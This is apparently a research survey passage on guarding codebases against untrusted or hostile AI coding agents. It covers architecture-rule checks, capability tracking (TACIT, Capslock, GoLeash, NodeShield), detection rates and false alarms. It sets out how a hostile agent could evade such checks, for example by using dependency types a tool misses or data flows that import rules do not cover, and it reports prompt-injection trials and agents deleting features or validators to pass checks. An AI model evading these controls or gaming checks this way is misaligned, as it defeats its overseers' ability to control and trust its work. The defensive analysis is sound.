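False alarms are also a problem. Cui and colleagues cite Wedyan and colleagues, who compared warnings with known faults in some open-source projects and classed 96% of the warnings as spurious. That figure may be too high, because a warning about a real fault that nobody had yet recorded would presumably have been counted as spurious.

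Cui and colleagues studied 350 analyser errors that the developers of PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube, three popular Java tools, had confirmed and fixed. Of these, 80 were misses and 270 were false alarms. These counts don't show how often the tools make each kind of error, because programmers see false alarms and are annoyed by them, while a miss usually leaves no trace. SonarQube's 100 false alarms and 3 misses probably reflect what its users noticed more than how it performs.

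The researchers also searched for errors directly, using an automated method based on their findings. Of the 14 new errors they found, 12 were misses, which reversed the earlier proportions. The sample is small and the method may favour misses, but the result fits the suspicion that complaints undercount misses.

Of the 350 errors, 101 occurred because the analyser did not handle some language feature or library, which is the cause that theory predicts. In another 21 cases the written specification of the rule was wrong, and in 9 the specification was right but the rule's code did not follow it. A team that writes its own architecture rules can also make the last two kinds of mistake.

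### What false alarms cost

Agents can submit changes much faster than people can review them, so even a low rate of false alarms adds up. In an invented example, agents at one company submit 10,000 changes a month, five of which are deliberately harmful. An analyser flags 80% of the harmful changes and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
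| Harmless | 200 | 9,795 | 9,995 |
| Total | 204 | 9,796 | 10,000 |

Only one flagged change in 51 is harmful. In general, if p is the share of changes that are harmful, d the share of harmful changes that the tool flags and f the share of harmless changes that it flags, the chance that a flagged change is harmful is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

which here is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.01999), or about 2%.

If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each flag, the company pays for 68 hours of review a month to catch four of the five harmful changes. If the agents submit ten times as many changes in the same proportions, review takes 680 hours a month. Reviewers may also read a flag less carefully after fifty harmless ones in a row.

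A better detection rate would barely help with this. Even if the tool flagged all five harmful changes, only 5 of its 205 flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would help far more, because it would leave about ten false alarms and make 4 flags in 14 correct. When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether people can use the tool. Scanners that search public registries for malicious packages have the same problem, because most uploads are harmless.

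This favours narrow dependency rules, which ordinary code seldom breaks. At the 0.29% rate that Ghimire and Damian measured for agents' commits, the invented company would see about 29 innocent violations a month. If the check also caught four of the five harmful changes, 4 of the 33 flags, or about 12%, would mark one of them. But catching four of five is a generous assumption, since sabotage often needs no new dependency. The other 29 flags would mark real violations, which somebody would have to fix or permit anyway.

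### Accidents and deliberate choices

The detection rates above all come from code whose authors were not trying to evade the tool, so they are a poor guide to how much it would detect if an author were trying to.

Conformance tools behave consistently. A tool that fails to detect a given type of dependency today will normally fail tomorrow as well, so a score of 77% doesn't mean that every violation runs a 77% risk of detection. Take the simple case in which a tool always detects some types and never detects others. Let dₜ be 1 if it detects type t and 0 if it doesn't, and let wₜ be the share of accidental violations that are of type t. The detection rate for accidents is the weighted average

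D = Σ wₜdₜ

For an author who knows the tool and can use any type, the relevant number is the smallest dₜ, which is zero if the tool misses even one type that would serve the author's purpose. Raising the average from 77% to 97% would greatly help a team worried about carelessness, but it might do nothing to stop this author.

Most cases will fall between these extremes. The agent may not know which tool it faces, or its goal may require a type of violation that the tool detects. An agent that causes harm by mistake doesn't choose the type, so the average detection rate is the right figure for it. Ordinary code repeats the same violation, which gives a tool several chances to notice it, but an agent may not write code that way.

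The selection of test cases adds another bias. Cui and colleagues left out reports that the developers had not accepted, some of which described SpotBugs failures on programs that people seemed unlikely to write. The developers' choice was sensible for a tool that serves human programmers with limited time for repairs, but an untrusted agent may write code that no person would. The excluded reports could therefore include some of the misses that matter most here.

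Security researchers have repeatedly found that malicious code written to evade a particular detector gets past it more often than other malicious code does. Raising the average detection rate will not by itself solve this. The stricter gate, which rejects any construct the tool cannot resolve, addresses the problem more directly, but it also raises a false alarm for every harmless use of such a construct.

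## Experiments on whether coding agents keep to architectural rules

Since late 2025, researchers have measured how often language models break architectural rules when they write code, and whether automatic checks reduce violations. Nobody in these experiments instructed the agents to cause harm or planted hidden commands for them to follow, so the results cover only accidental violations. They do not show how well the same rules would work against a hostile author.

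### How often agents break the rules

Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, tested whether three models would follow an architectural rule when given a reason to break it. Each model had to write a small book-lending service in Python whose business logic was not allowed to import database code, a web framework or any other outside library. The prompt also described this logic as too slow and required a cache, which a careless programmer might add by importing a forbidden library. Slater ran each model five times and checked the imports with a program. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 never broke the rule, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet broke it once, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B broke it four times. Claude broke it by importing Python's own `time` module, which did no structural damage.

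Five runs per model is very few. A model that broke the rule 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all five runs without breaking it (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The models also answered a single prompt, so they had no chance to test and correct their work as an agent would.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested agents that could write files, run commands and revise their code. The agents built a task-management program with five services, such as one for users and one for comments. The services were not allowed to call each other directly and had to communicate through an event bus, a component that passes announcements from one service to others. An automated check found violations in 3 of the 15 programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7 of the 15 by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

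Agents usually change existing programs, and many design rules are not about dependencies. For *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,787 design constraints from code review discussions in six open-source projects and matched them to 495 issues for agents to resolve. Three language models voted on whether each patch followed the constraints that applied to it. In a sample, their verdicts matched human experts' verdicts 80.8% of the time. Depending on the agent, roughly 36% to 46% of patches violated at least one constraint.

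One of these constraints, from the web framework Django, requires a file-locking function to catch only one particular error. The agents' patch caught a much broader family of errors. A dependency check would not detect this, so the figures from Yu and colleagues are not rates of layering violations. But they do show that passing tests is a poor substitute for a design check, since the association between passing the tests and respecting the constraints was below 0.12 for every agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

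Apart from GPT-5.1's five clean runs, these rates are all far above what Ghimire and Damian found in real projects, where five of 1,728 agent-assisted commits (0.29%) were confirmed to break a dependency rule. One of the five imported a GUI toolkit into a layer that was not supposed to use one. Much of the difference in rates probably comes from what each study counted. A commit may change a few lines and add no imports, whereas Canedo's agents wrote whole programs. People may also have caught some violations before the code reached the scanned branch. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a reliable comparison between agent-assisted and other commits would need about 54,000 commits, seven times as many as they had.

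### The format of the guidance

Canedo mainly wanted to know whether the way a team writes down its architecture affects how well agents follow it. The experiment described the same design in five formats:

- ordinary prose
- diagrams with a numbered list of constraints
- OpenAPI, a standard format for describing a web interface
- C4, a notation that breaks a system into successively smaller parts
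- TypeScript contracts, which declare each service's operations in code and come with explicit import rules

Six models built the program three times from each description, making 90 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 10. Scores for the best and worst formats differed by 0.17 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.92 points for GPT-5, the two strongest models, and by 0.83 to 2.42 points for the four weaker models. Canedo concludes that structured descriptions mostly help weaker models.

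The evidence for this is suggestive at best. GPT-5 had a slightly larger gap than the weaker GPT-5-mini, and the largest gap, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, was mainly due to one unusually low average. Chance could also produce gaps of this size with only three trials per format. Three programs that Sonnet built from the same diagrams scored between 7.25 and 9.50, a range wider than the gap between formats for five of the six models. However, the counts of rule violations support it for Haiku, which committed ten violations across its three prose trials and none with TypeScript contracts.

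Having some guidance mattered more than its format. When Canedo gave Sonnet only a list of required features, its average score was 5.08, compared with 8.42 with the prose description. None of the three programs it wrote from the list had an event bus. The automated check still found no violations, because the agent had used a shared data store, which a ban on imports between services does not cover.

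The check also passed some programs that did have the prescribed parts. In 11 of the 90 trials, it found no violations, but the judge scored compliance with the constraints at 5 or less. In some of these programs, the services worked together through the router, the component that receives web requests, or through objects passed to them when they were created. These programs show the gap between dependencies and information flow, which appeared here without any intent to evade the rule. The judge also made mistakes, and once gave a perfect score to a program with a forbidden import. When GPT-5 judged a sample of the same programs, it scored compliance 1.27 points higher on average.

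More rules can also make a coding task harder. Canedo and Ghimire and Damian both cite an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which agents built the server side of web applications. Adding structural constraints lowered the agents' performance by about 27 to 30 percentage points on average. A team that tightens its architecture may therefore get more ordinary bugs from an honest agent.

### Turning written rules into checks

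Many violations remain even when agents receive written guidance. Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints relevant to each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell by at most 6.35 percentage points and stayed above 30%.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) instead converts written instructions into checks that run while the agent works. Many teams keep these instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of a session. ContextCov reads each instruction together with the headings above it, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then rewrites the instruction as a rule that makes sense on its own. Rules about commands become filters that can block a command before it runs, and rules about coding style become searches of the source code.

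ContextCov divides architectural rules into deterministic constraints, which an ordinary program can verify, and semantic constraints, which require a judgement about what the code is for. Sharma illustrates both with the instruction file for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. The editor's layers run from `base`, which holds general utilities, up to `workbench`, the main application. An agent that needs a function to tidy up file paths might put it in `workbench`, next to the code that will call it, although a general utility belongs in `base`. A program can check where files are and what they import, so ContextCov can reject a misplaced file and list the allowed locations for the agent.

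The same instruction file forbids components from using each other's storage keys (the names under which they save data) as a shortcut for changing one another. File locations and imports are not enough to detect this, because it depends on which component a key belongs to and why the code uses it. ContextCov therefore uses a language model for this check. Because the model may be wrong, a violation it flags produces a warning and does not block the change.

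Translating prose into a check can change its meaning. The VS Code file describes four subdirectories of `workbench`, and the generated check allows only those four. In Sharma's example, the code that calls the new function is in a fifth subdirectory, `common`, so the check would presumably flag existing code as well. Sharma chose to interpret ambiguous instructions strictly and expects developers to correct the wording when a check goes too far. Human reviewers examined 384 of the violations that ContextCov reported in existing code and judged 83% correct.

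Sharma then ran an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The projects had no suitable instruction files, so a language model wrote some from their contributor guides and configuration files. With the instructions alone, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations. The figure was 50.3% when a second model criticised the patches and the agent revised them, and 88.3% with ContextCov's checks. None of the violations that remained with the checks was architectural. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs with the checks, 172 compared with 159.

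This experiment directly compares written guidance with enforcement, but it used the same checks to give the agent feedback and to score the results. The 88.3% therefore measures how well the agent satisfied ContextCov's interpretation of the rules, which is sometimes wrong. The compliance figures also combine rules about commands, coding style and architecture, so they do not show how often the agent broke architectural rules when it had only the written instructions. The larger number of fixed bugs is better evidence that the checks did no harm, because the projects' own tests determined which bugs were fixed.

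Canedo cites a similar result from CodeSpec, a system that writes architecture specifications as programs that check the code. On complex tasks, 71.8% of attempts passed with these specifications and 43.8% with textual ones.

### Repairs that delete the feature

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested whether agents can repair violations already in a change. The experiment used 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. The pull requests contained 31 planted defects, and nine of them broke only an architecture rule, for instance by making a data module import code that handles web requests. Three Anthropic models worked on each pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch.

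On their own, the models often removed the violation by deleting a file that the pull request had added, which also removed the new feature. CodeAssure has a separate check for such deletions, so Wynter also ran the experiment with that check turned off.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture repairs, alone (of 45 runs) | 5 | 19 | 13 |
| Architecture repairs, with findings (of 45 runs) | 35 | 41 | 45 |
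| Feature removed, alone (of 125 runs) | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Feature removed, with findings but no deletion check (of 125 runs) | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| Feature removed, with findings and deletion check (of 125 runs) | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these repairs did not compile or had quietly removed part of the feature. When these are counted as failures, Haiku succeeded in 26% of all its runs without the findings and 69% with them. Sonnet's success rate rose from 46% to 90%, and Fable's, the largest model of the three, rose from 45% to 93%.

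Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure. The checker already had the rules that the planted defects broke, but agents working alone often had to guess them because only four of the ten projects had instruction files. These agents also had only one session, while agents given the checker's findings could have a second. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to tell an agent exactly what is wrong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement. Nine free analysis tools detected only 8 of the 31 defects, mostly because they lacked project-specific rules.

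Deleting a whole file is easy to detect, but the checks missed some smaller deletions. In two Python pull requests, the forbidden import belonged to a validator, code that checks data before the program accepts it. In 21 repairs, the agent deleted the validator and kept the rest of the file. The code then passed the layering rule and, in the runs that used it, the deletion check. An honest agent can thus weaken a program's defences while trying to satisfy an architecture rule.

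An agent given a checker's findings can also overlook problems that the checker missed. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. Haiku repaired all four in every run without the findings, but when given them, it fixed only the reported call in four of five runs.

### Language models as detectors

Semantic constraints need a detector that can interpret both the rule and the code. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models as detectors in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*. They used 980 architectural decision records (short documents in which developers explain a design choice) from 109 projects. For each decision, a search program retrieved the five most relevant pieces of code. One model, Marco-o1, judged whether the code complied with the decision, violated it, or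 gave too little information to tell. The other three then reviewed its answer.

Human experts checked 305 decisions. Marco-o1 was right about 91% of them, and the other models about 83% to 90%. Marco-o1 caught 88% of the violations. It did worse on cases where the code could not settle the question, identifying only 69% of them.

Su and colleagues told the models to count a decision as violated if the retrieved code showed no sign of it, so a failed search could be counted as a violation. The three reviewing models received Marco-o1's answer before producing their own, which probably increased their agreement with it. All four models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and current models may well do better.

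At least one model was wrong in 92 of the 305 cases. Of these, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as how a team packages its program and runs it on a cloud service. Another 24 concerned broad principles or intentions, and 16 concerned how modules interact. Su and colleagues do not report how many decisions of each kind the sample contained, so these counts do not give an error rate for each kind. The 16 module cases involved data flows and responsibilities spread across several components, which dependency rules also handle poorly. A model given five fragments of code may have little chance of following such a flow.

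### Instructions that do not match the code

All these methods assume that the written rules describe the architecture the team wants to enforce. Ghimire and Damian compared the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects with the code. The instruction files were accurate about where things are. An estimated 2.2% of their 41,090 references to files and folders were wrong, and developers corrected 61% of the references that later went out of date.

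The dependency rules were less reliable. The code already broke 33 of them when developers wrote them down, and for 26 of those, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. Many of these rules describe a planned change. One project told agents not to import a particular Go library in business code, which already imported it in 107 places. Ghimire and Damian did not test whether an agent would follow the instruction or the existing code.

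About half of the dependency rules they found could not be checked automatically, often because the text named a part of the system without specifying which folders belonged to it. A team that wants to enforce its instructions may therefore have to rewrite many of them first.

### A violation as a warning sign

Experiments with cooperative agents can still help a team that worries about hostile ones. If honest agents rarely break a rule, a violation gives reviewers more reason to look closely at the change. Let h be the chance that an honest change breaks the rule and s the chance that a hostile change does. By Bayes' rule,

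odds of hostility after a violation = odds before × s/h

Suppose h is 0.29%, the rate for agent-assisted commits, and s is 10%, an invented figure. A violation would then multiply the odds that a change is harmful by about 34. In the invented company where 5 changes in 10,000 are harmful, a violation would raise the chance from 0.05% to about 1.7%. That would justify a closer look at the change but would be very weak grounds for an accusation.

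The result depends heavily on both numbers. If honest agents broke the rule 20% of the time, as Sonnet did when it built whole programs, a violation would halve the odds of hostility. A violation could also be mild evidence of honesty if hostile agents took care to follow the rules. With s at 0.1% and h at 0.29%, for example, honest agents would break the rule more often than hostile ones.

The experiments with cooperative agents provide estimates of h but not of s. None of them tested whether a violation helps to identify a hostile agent, and there seems to be no published test of this. A test would have to give honest and hostile agents the same tasks and rules, then compare how often each group broke the rules.

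Agents that used ContextCov corrected all their architectural violations before they finished, so the final patches contained none. A team that wanted to use violations as evidence would have to log the blocked attempts. The feedback might also help a hostile agent, since it explains what the check detects. Sharma designed ContextCov for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes and states that it is not meant to stop a malicious actor.

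The signal should be strongest for rules that the existing code follows. In the project with 107 forbidden imports, an agent could easily add one more by copying the surrounding code. In the billing program, where only Gateway uses the network library, an agent that imported the library into Reports would have no existing violation to copy.

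## Experiments that assume the code is hostile

In March 2026, Odersky and colleagues published tests of a defence against an agent whose model is working for an attacker. Their system, TACIT, replaces the agent's direct access to tools with short programs that the agent must write in a restricted form of Scala 3. Before a program can run, the compiler checks it and rejects it if it would exceed the agent's permissions. Other researchers have tested safeguards for the packages inside a finished program, using malicious code that they planted or collected from real attacks.

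### How TACIT restricts an agent

In TACIT, capabilities are ordinary program values, and the compiler tracks where they can go by recording them in types, the descriptions it uses to check that the parts of a program fit together. For example, a function that takes some text and writes it to a file `f` has the type

```scala
String ->{f} Unit
```

`String` is the input, `Unit` means the function returns no useful result, and the braces list the capabilities it may use. Without the braces, `String -> Unit` describes a pure function, which holds no capabilities. The compiler infers these lists and rejects code that uses a capability missing from its type.

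In TACIT, an agent asks for access to a directory and supplies a block of code to run with it. The access ends when the block does, and the compiler rejects any block whose result would extend that access beyond the block. In one run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from such a block and got a type error. Permissions to use the network or run commands work the same way, with a list of allowed hosts or commands. TACIT checks some conditions only when the program runs, such as whether a file lies inside the permitted directory.

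The sealed container for secret data has the type `Classified`. Its `map` operation applies a function to the contents and seals the result, but it accepts only pure functions. If the billing company protected its customer records this way, the compiler would accept the first of these lines and reject the second:

```scala
records.map(r => total(r))
records.map(r => println(r))
```

Printing requires a capability, so the function in the second line is not pure. If the agent prints the container itself, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real contents on a separate channel. To summarise a secret document, the agent can send the sealed text to a second language model that runs locally and that the user trusts.

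The restricted form of Scala is called safe mode, and it imposes six restrictions:

- no unchecked type conversions or pattern matches
- nothing from the library module for unsafe capability operations
- no annotations that switch off checks
- no reflection while the program runs
- capability tracking and checks for missing values always on
- no global objects or functions unless they are safe themselves

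Safe mode can't rule out exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because even dividing by zero can cause one. An exception raised while the program is handling a secret could reveal part of it, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can seal.

### Leaks with and without the types

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample project with a directory of secrets, including confidential documents and passwords for online services. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of ten hidden instructions designed to extract the secrets. Some were disguised as developers' notes or error messages, and some included Scala code for reading the secret files. In 11 more trials, the user was the attacker and either asked for secrets outright or pretended to have authority to see them. The researchers ran all 131 trials twice for each model, once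 with the secrets in sealed containers and once with the secrets as plain text.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks from hidden instructions, plain text (of 120) | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks from malicious users, plain text (of 11) | 2 | 8 |
| All leaks, sealed (of 131) | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate tasks done correctly, plain text | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| Legitimate tasks done correctly, sealed | 99.2% | 90.0% |

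No trial with typed protection leaked a secret. Without it, 1.5% of Sonnet's trials and 8.4% of MiniMax's did. The difference comes from 13 leaks, ten of them from malicious users. Sonnet resisted all 120 hidden instructions without the types, so those trials provide little evidence about the protection. The attacks were also fixed texts, and an attacker who adapted to the compiler's responses would be a harder test.

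A better reason to trust TACIT is that its types are supposed to work for every program, including untested ones. Researchers already have machine-checked proofs that the basic method of tracking capabilities is sound, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own proof.

They also tried TACIT on AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt-injection tests, with two other models. One attack in 1,926 counted as a success. The agent booked the hotel the user asked for but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended a different one. Quoting public reviews broke no rule in TACIT, so this was arguably a flaw in the scoring.

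The protection did little harm to performance on most tasks. On simulated customer-service jobs, agents that wrote typed Scala solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more of them than agents that called tools in the usual way. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems. Sonnet's higher success rate with sealed secrets may be an artefact of the plain-text trials, in which it sometimes ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

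Results on AgentDojo were more mixed. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, while CaMeL, a rival system that tracks secret data as the program runs, completed 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL only 1.4%.

TACIT's guarantees don't cover wrong results, side channels or external commands. The exclusion of external commands matters a great deal for coding agents, which constantly run compilers and tests. These programs run outside safe mode, and the researchers recommend adding a sandbox for them.

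### Code the agent runs and code it commits

TACIT checks the code that an agent runs in order to act. A coding agent also writes code for other people to run later, which TACIT treats as plain text being saved to a file. On SWE-bench Lite, the compiler checked the Scala that opened and edited the project's files, but not the repairs. If an agent had permission to edit Invoicing, TACIT would let it save a version with the wrong totals. TACIT would also let an agent with access to Reports add a call to Gateway, which an ordinary architecture check would catch.

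Odersky and colleagues did not test whether the result carries over to committed code. In principle, a team could write the product in safe Scala and run the same compiler as a merge gate. Tracked capabilities make this easier than older capability systems do because they can be global, so the team would not have to pass each one by hand through the whole program. But few products are written in Scala, and safe mode was available only in nightly builds of the compiler when the software company VirtusLab described it in *safe scala an introduction*. Scala's official documentation recommends safe mode for all code that agents generate.

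*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, lets a running program request code from a model. The generated code can use the program's own variables and functions. The request states the type of result the program needs, and if any part of the code fails the compiler's checks, none of it runs. In one example, a model had to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. It wrote the subtraction correctly but returned a sentence, so the compiler rejected the code and the balance stayed at 100.

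The basic checks in LACUNA address honest mistakes. Zhao and colleagues extend the threat model to include an AI that writes harmful code on purpose, provided capability tracking is switched on. The AI's code can then use only the tools and data that the surrounding program makes available at that point. It could still subtract the wrong amount, such as 60, and return a number, because the types don't specify the right amount.

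### Capslock and capcheck

Most teams can't move their code to a new language, but they can measure what their existing packages are able to do. In 2023, Google launched Capslock to do this, initially for Go. In Capslock, a "capability" is a label for something code can do, such as `FILES` or `NETWORK`. The tool reports these labels but doesn't restrict the code.

Capslock starts from functions in Go's standard library that open files, connect to the network, run other programs or do something else privileged. It builds a call graph and labels each function that can reach one of them, directly or through other packages. Google acknowledges in *Caveats*, a page in the tool's documentation, that this over-approximation produces false positives. If a function reads a file only when its caller requests it, every caller still gets the `FILES` label.

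Capslock gives separate labels to several kinds of code that it can't follow, including some uses of reflection, direct memory access, C code and calls to other programs. A sample report in Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* also has an `UNANALYZED` category. These labels come close to the stricter gate's set U of unresolved constructs, but Google states that Capslock doesn't report certain data races (errors in which parts of a program use the same data at the same time), even though they can cause arbitrary behaviour.

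The free tool in git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) turns these reports into a merge gate. It stores each package's current capabilities in a lock file, which serves as the baseline, and analyses the code again after every change. If C(p) is the stored set of capabilities for package p and C′(p) is the new set, the build fails when

C′(p) \ C(p)

contains anything for any package. The error message shows the chain of calls that leads to the new capability. A developer can then remove the call or run an update command that accepts it. If the analysis itself fails, capcheck returns a different error code, much like the separate outcome that Zhang proposed for incomplete scans.

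Detecting exfiltration depends heavily on the settings. The sample configuration ignores `FILES` and `NETWORK`, and git-pkgs advises most projects to ignore noisy capabilities and watch for rarer ones, such as running other programs. A team that wants to keep Reports off the network would have to watch `NETWORK` as well. In the billing program, Invoicing already has that label because it may use Gateway, so a new direct connection from Invoicing would not change its labels, though a finer setting that tracks individual functions might detect it. An architecture rule that only Gateway may import the network library would catch the direct use.

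Ordinary updates seldom trigger this kind of alarm. McClintock and Dethridge found in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that less than 2% of new versions of Go packages add a capability. That is still many alarms for each harmful update if harmful updates are as rare as harmful changes were in the invented company. They also found that 9% of Go packages can run other programs through a dependency, so even that capability is too common to be strong evidence of malice.

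A Rust version, cargo-capslock, is less mature. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* describes it as an experiment that needs significant work before production use. It reports on a whole program, so it could show that the billing program uses the network but not which module does. Its static mode can't analyze code inside C libraries. A second mode monitors the program as it runs and gives exact results for the code that runs, but misses everything else. That mode had no sandbox when Harvey described it, so a user had to trust the code enough to run it.

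Researchers have tested static scanners on hostile code mainly with agent skills, small bundles of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. These scanners are meant to recognise malice, which is harder than listing capabilities. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the strongest outside scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, flagged none. *SkillsMetric* (2026) found that static analysis did well on attacks that leave traces in the structure of the code, such as suspicious combinations of imports, but badly when the harm depended on intent. A command that deletes a user's projects looks the same as one that cleans up a temporary directory. Capslock lists capabilities, which doesn't depend on intent, but somebody still has to decide whether each capability is appropriate.

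### GoLeash and package permissions at run time

Cesarano and colleagues argue that static analysis is a poor basis for package permissions because it both understates and overstates what a package does, and overstating grants unneeded permissions that an attacker could use. Their system, GoLeash, instead monitors the program as it runs.

A Go program must make a system call to the operating system to open a file or a connection. GoLeash intercepts each system call and reads the stack trace, which lists the functions active when the call was made. It skips Go's own library functions and attributes the call to the first package below them. A team first runs the program on normal work while GoLeash records which capabilities each package uses and through which chains of packages. After someone has reviewed the record, GoLeash treats it as a policy and can log a violation or stop the program.

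Because GoLeash records the call chain, it can detect an unexpected caller, as an architecture check can. Suppose Gateway may send data, but only when Invoicing calls it. If Reports calls Gateway, GoLeash reports a violation because the chain is new, even though Gateway has permission to use the network.

To test this, Cesarano and colleagues planted five kinds of malicious code in five large Go programs, including Kubernetes, which runs much of the world's cloud software. One kind sent system details to an outside server, and another downloaded malicious files. They planted each kind in every package that ran during normal work, one package at a time, producing 3,265 altered programs. GoLeash detected 98% of them on average. A coarser monitor with one policy for the whole program detected 32%.

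The coarse monitor either caught a given attack in every package of a program or missed it in all of them. It caught two of the five kinds of attack only because they used a rare operation that some of the programs never otherwise performed. The other three kinds, including the one that sent data out, used only capabilities that some package in the program already had, so the monitor never caught them.

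GoLeash has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it misses malicious code in a package that already has the permissions that code needs. The median package in Kubernetes used only three capabilities, so randomly placed code usually stood out. An untrusted coding agent might be working on a package with broad permissions, such as Gateway, where the 98% figure would be a poor guide.

Hiding the malicious code made little difference to detection. Cesarano and colleagues disguised two of the attacks in four ways, such as writing them in C, and the average detection rates ranged from 92% to 100%. Disguised code still has to make a system call to reach the network.

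They also compared GoLeash with Capslock. Adding up their results for the undisguised attack that sent data out gives the following totals for the five programs:

| Packages with planted code | Number | Flagged by GoLeash | Flagged by Capslock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran, and both tools could analyse them | 288 | 284 | 176 |
| Ran, but only GoLeash could analyse them | 365 | 364 | 0 |
| Were imported but did not run | 1,056 | 0 | 725 |

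GoLeash did far better than Capslock on code that ran. Capslock's categories are broader (it treats reading and writing files as one capability, for example), so a package often already had the label that the attack needed. Its call graph also missed many packages entirely. Yet Capslock flagged more packages overall, 901 compared with 648, because it could examine code that the test never reached. At least one tool flagged 1,374 of the 1,709 packages, about 80%. Cesarano and colleagues recommend using both.

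For a merge gate, the packages that did not run deserve more weight than they get in the headline figure. An agent may add code that runs only once a year. A static tool can examine that code before anyone merges it, while GoLeash could stop it only once it ran. The test produced no false alarms, but GoLeash had learned its policies from the same work it then monitored, so rare but legitimate operations could set off alarms in normal use.

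Cesarano and colleagues leave planted logic flaws out of their threat model, though GoLeash might still detect a later attack that exploits one. They also leave out attacks during development, such as malicious tests or build scripts, which mostly threaten developers' own machines. A coding agent writes tests and build scripts as part of its normal work, so a team would need a different safeguard for those.

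### What a test run leaves out

The verdict on a package can depend on which tests are run. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks Python packages before a program uses them. The system finds the package functions that the program refers to, has a language model write small tests that call them, and runs the tests in an isolated environment. It then subtracts the capabilities seen in an earlier version of the package from those seen in the new one, as capcheck does with static results.

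Preflight was tested on packages from four real attacks. It judged a compromised version of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, malicious when the test used the library's server but clean when the test used only its client functions. The clean verdict may have been right for a program that never uses the server, but Preflight ties each verdict to one exact version of the program, so the verdict would be out of date once an agent edited the program. In two of the other attacks, the malicious behaviour appeared only when the test called a particular function, not when it imported the package.

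Jandali and colleagues also tested 100 harmless packages and had no false alarms, though with a sample that size the true false-alarm rate could still be around 3%. One of the four malicious verdicts is weaker than it looks, because two of the three suspicious network addresses it depended on belonged to the test environment. With only the remaining address, Preflight would have rated the package suspicious rather than malicious.

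### NodeShield and the limits of dependency rules

*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) comes closest to testing an architecture check against hostile code. It enforces two lists while a program runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. The first, a software bill of materials, lists the program's packages and which packages each one may import. The second gives each package up to seven capabilities, such as access to files or the network. NodeShield wraps every source file in code that intercepts its imports and hides any privileged functions the package isn't allowed to use.

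Cornelissen and Balliu ran 67 samples of known malicious code, from 46 packages, and found that NodeShield could prevent 66 of the attacks. The import list alone was rarely enough. Of four malicious updates that attacked while the program was running, the import list stopped only one, which had secretly loaded a package outside its declared dependencies. The capability list stopped that attack and two more. The fourth update, the only failure among the 67 samples, got through because the previous, harmless version already used both files and the network.

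This result suggests that rules about internal dependencies won't stop malicious code by themselves. Most of the attacks directly accessed the system's files, network or commands without needing another package. A rule that controls access to the system, like the one that lets only Gateway import the network library, would address more of them. However, the samples came from outside packages, and an agent working inside a codebase may have more reason to use other modules in that codebase.

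The 66 successes also depend on careful human decisions. In 37 of the 46 packages, the malicious code was present from the first version, so there was no harmless version to use as a baseline. Cornelissen and Balliu therefore tested these packages as if a developer had granted them no capabilities. A developer who approved everything the package asked for would have let many of these attacks through. Code that an agent writes from scratch raises the same problem because it has no earlier version either.

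NodeShield can also create the capability list automatically by searching the source code for certain words and imports. This crude method missed three capabilities in a 2018 attack because the attacker had disguised the code. The omission helped, because NodeShield stops running code from using any capability that isn't on the list, whereas capcheck lets a change pass when it misses a capability. NodeShield's approach can also stop harmless code. On 24 harmless programs, Cornelissen and Balliu counted 18 false violations, or 4.65% of the accesses they compared. Those runs covered only about 15% of the lines of code on average, so longer use might reveal more.

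Both enforcers have modest overhead for most servers. GoLeash added 1.3% to 5.1% to the processor time for each request. NodeShield slowed responses by less than 2% but increased memory use by between 43% and 251%. On average, developers had to review fewer than one changed capability each time they updated an existing package.

### Guarantees and trusted components

The four designs support different conclusions, and each depends on components that an untrusted agent must not be able to change.

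| Design | What it establishes if it works | Main trusted components |
|---|---|---|
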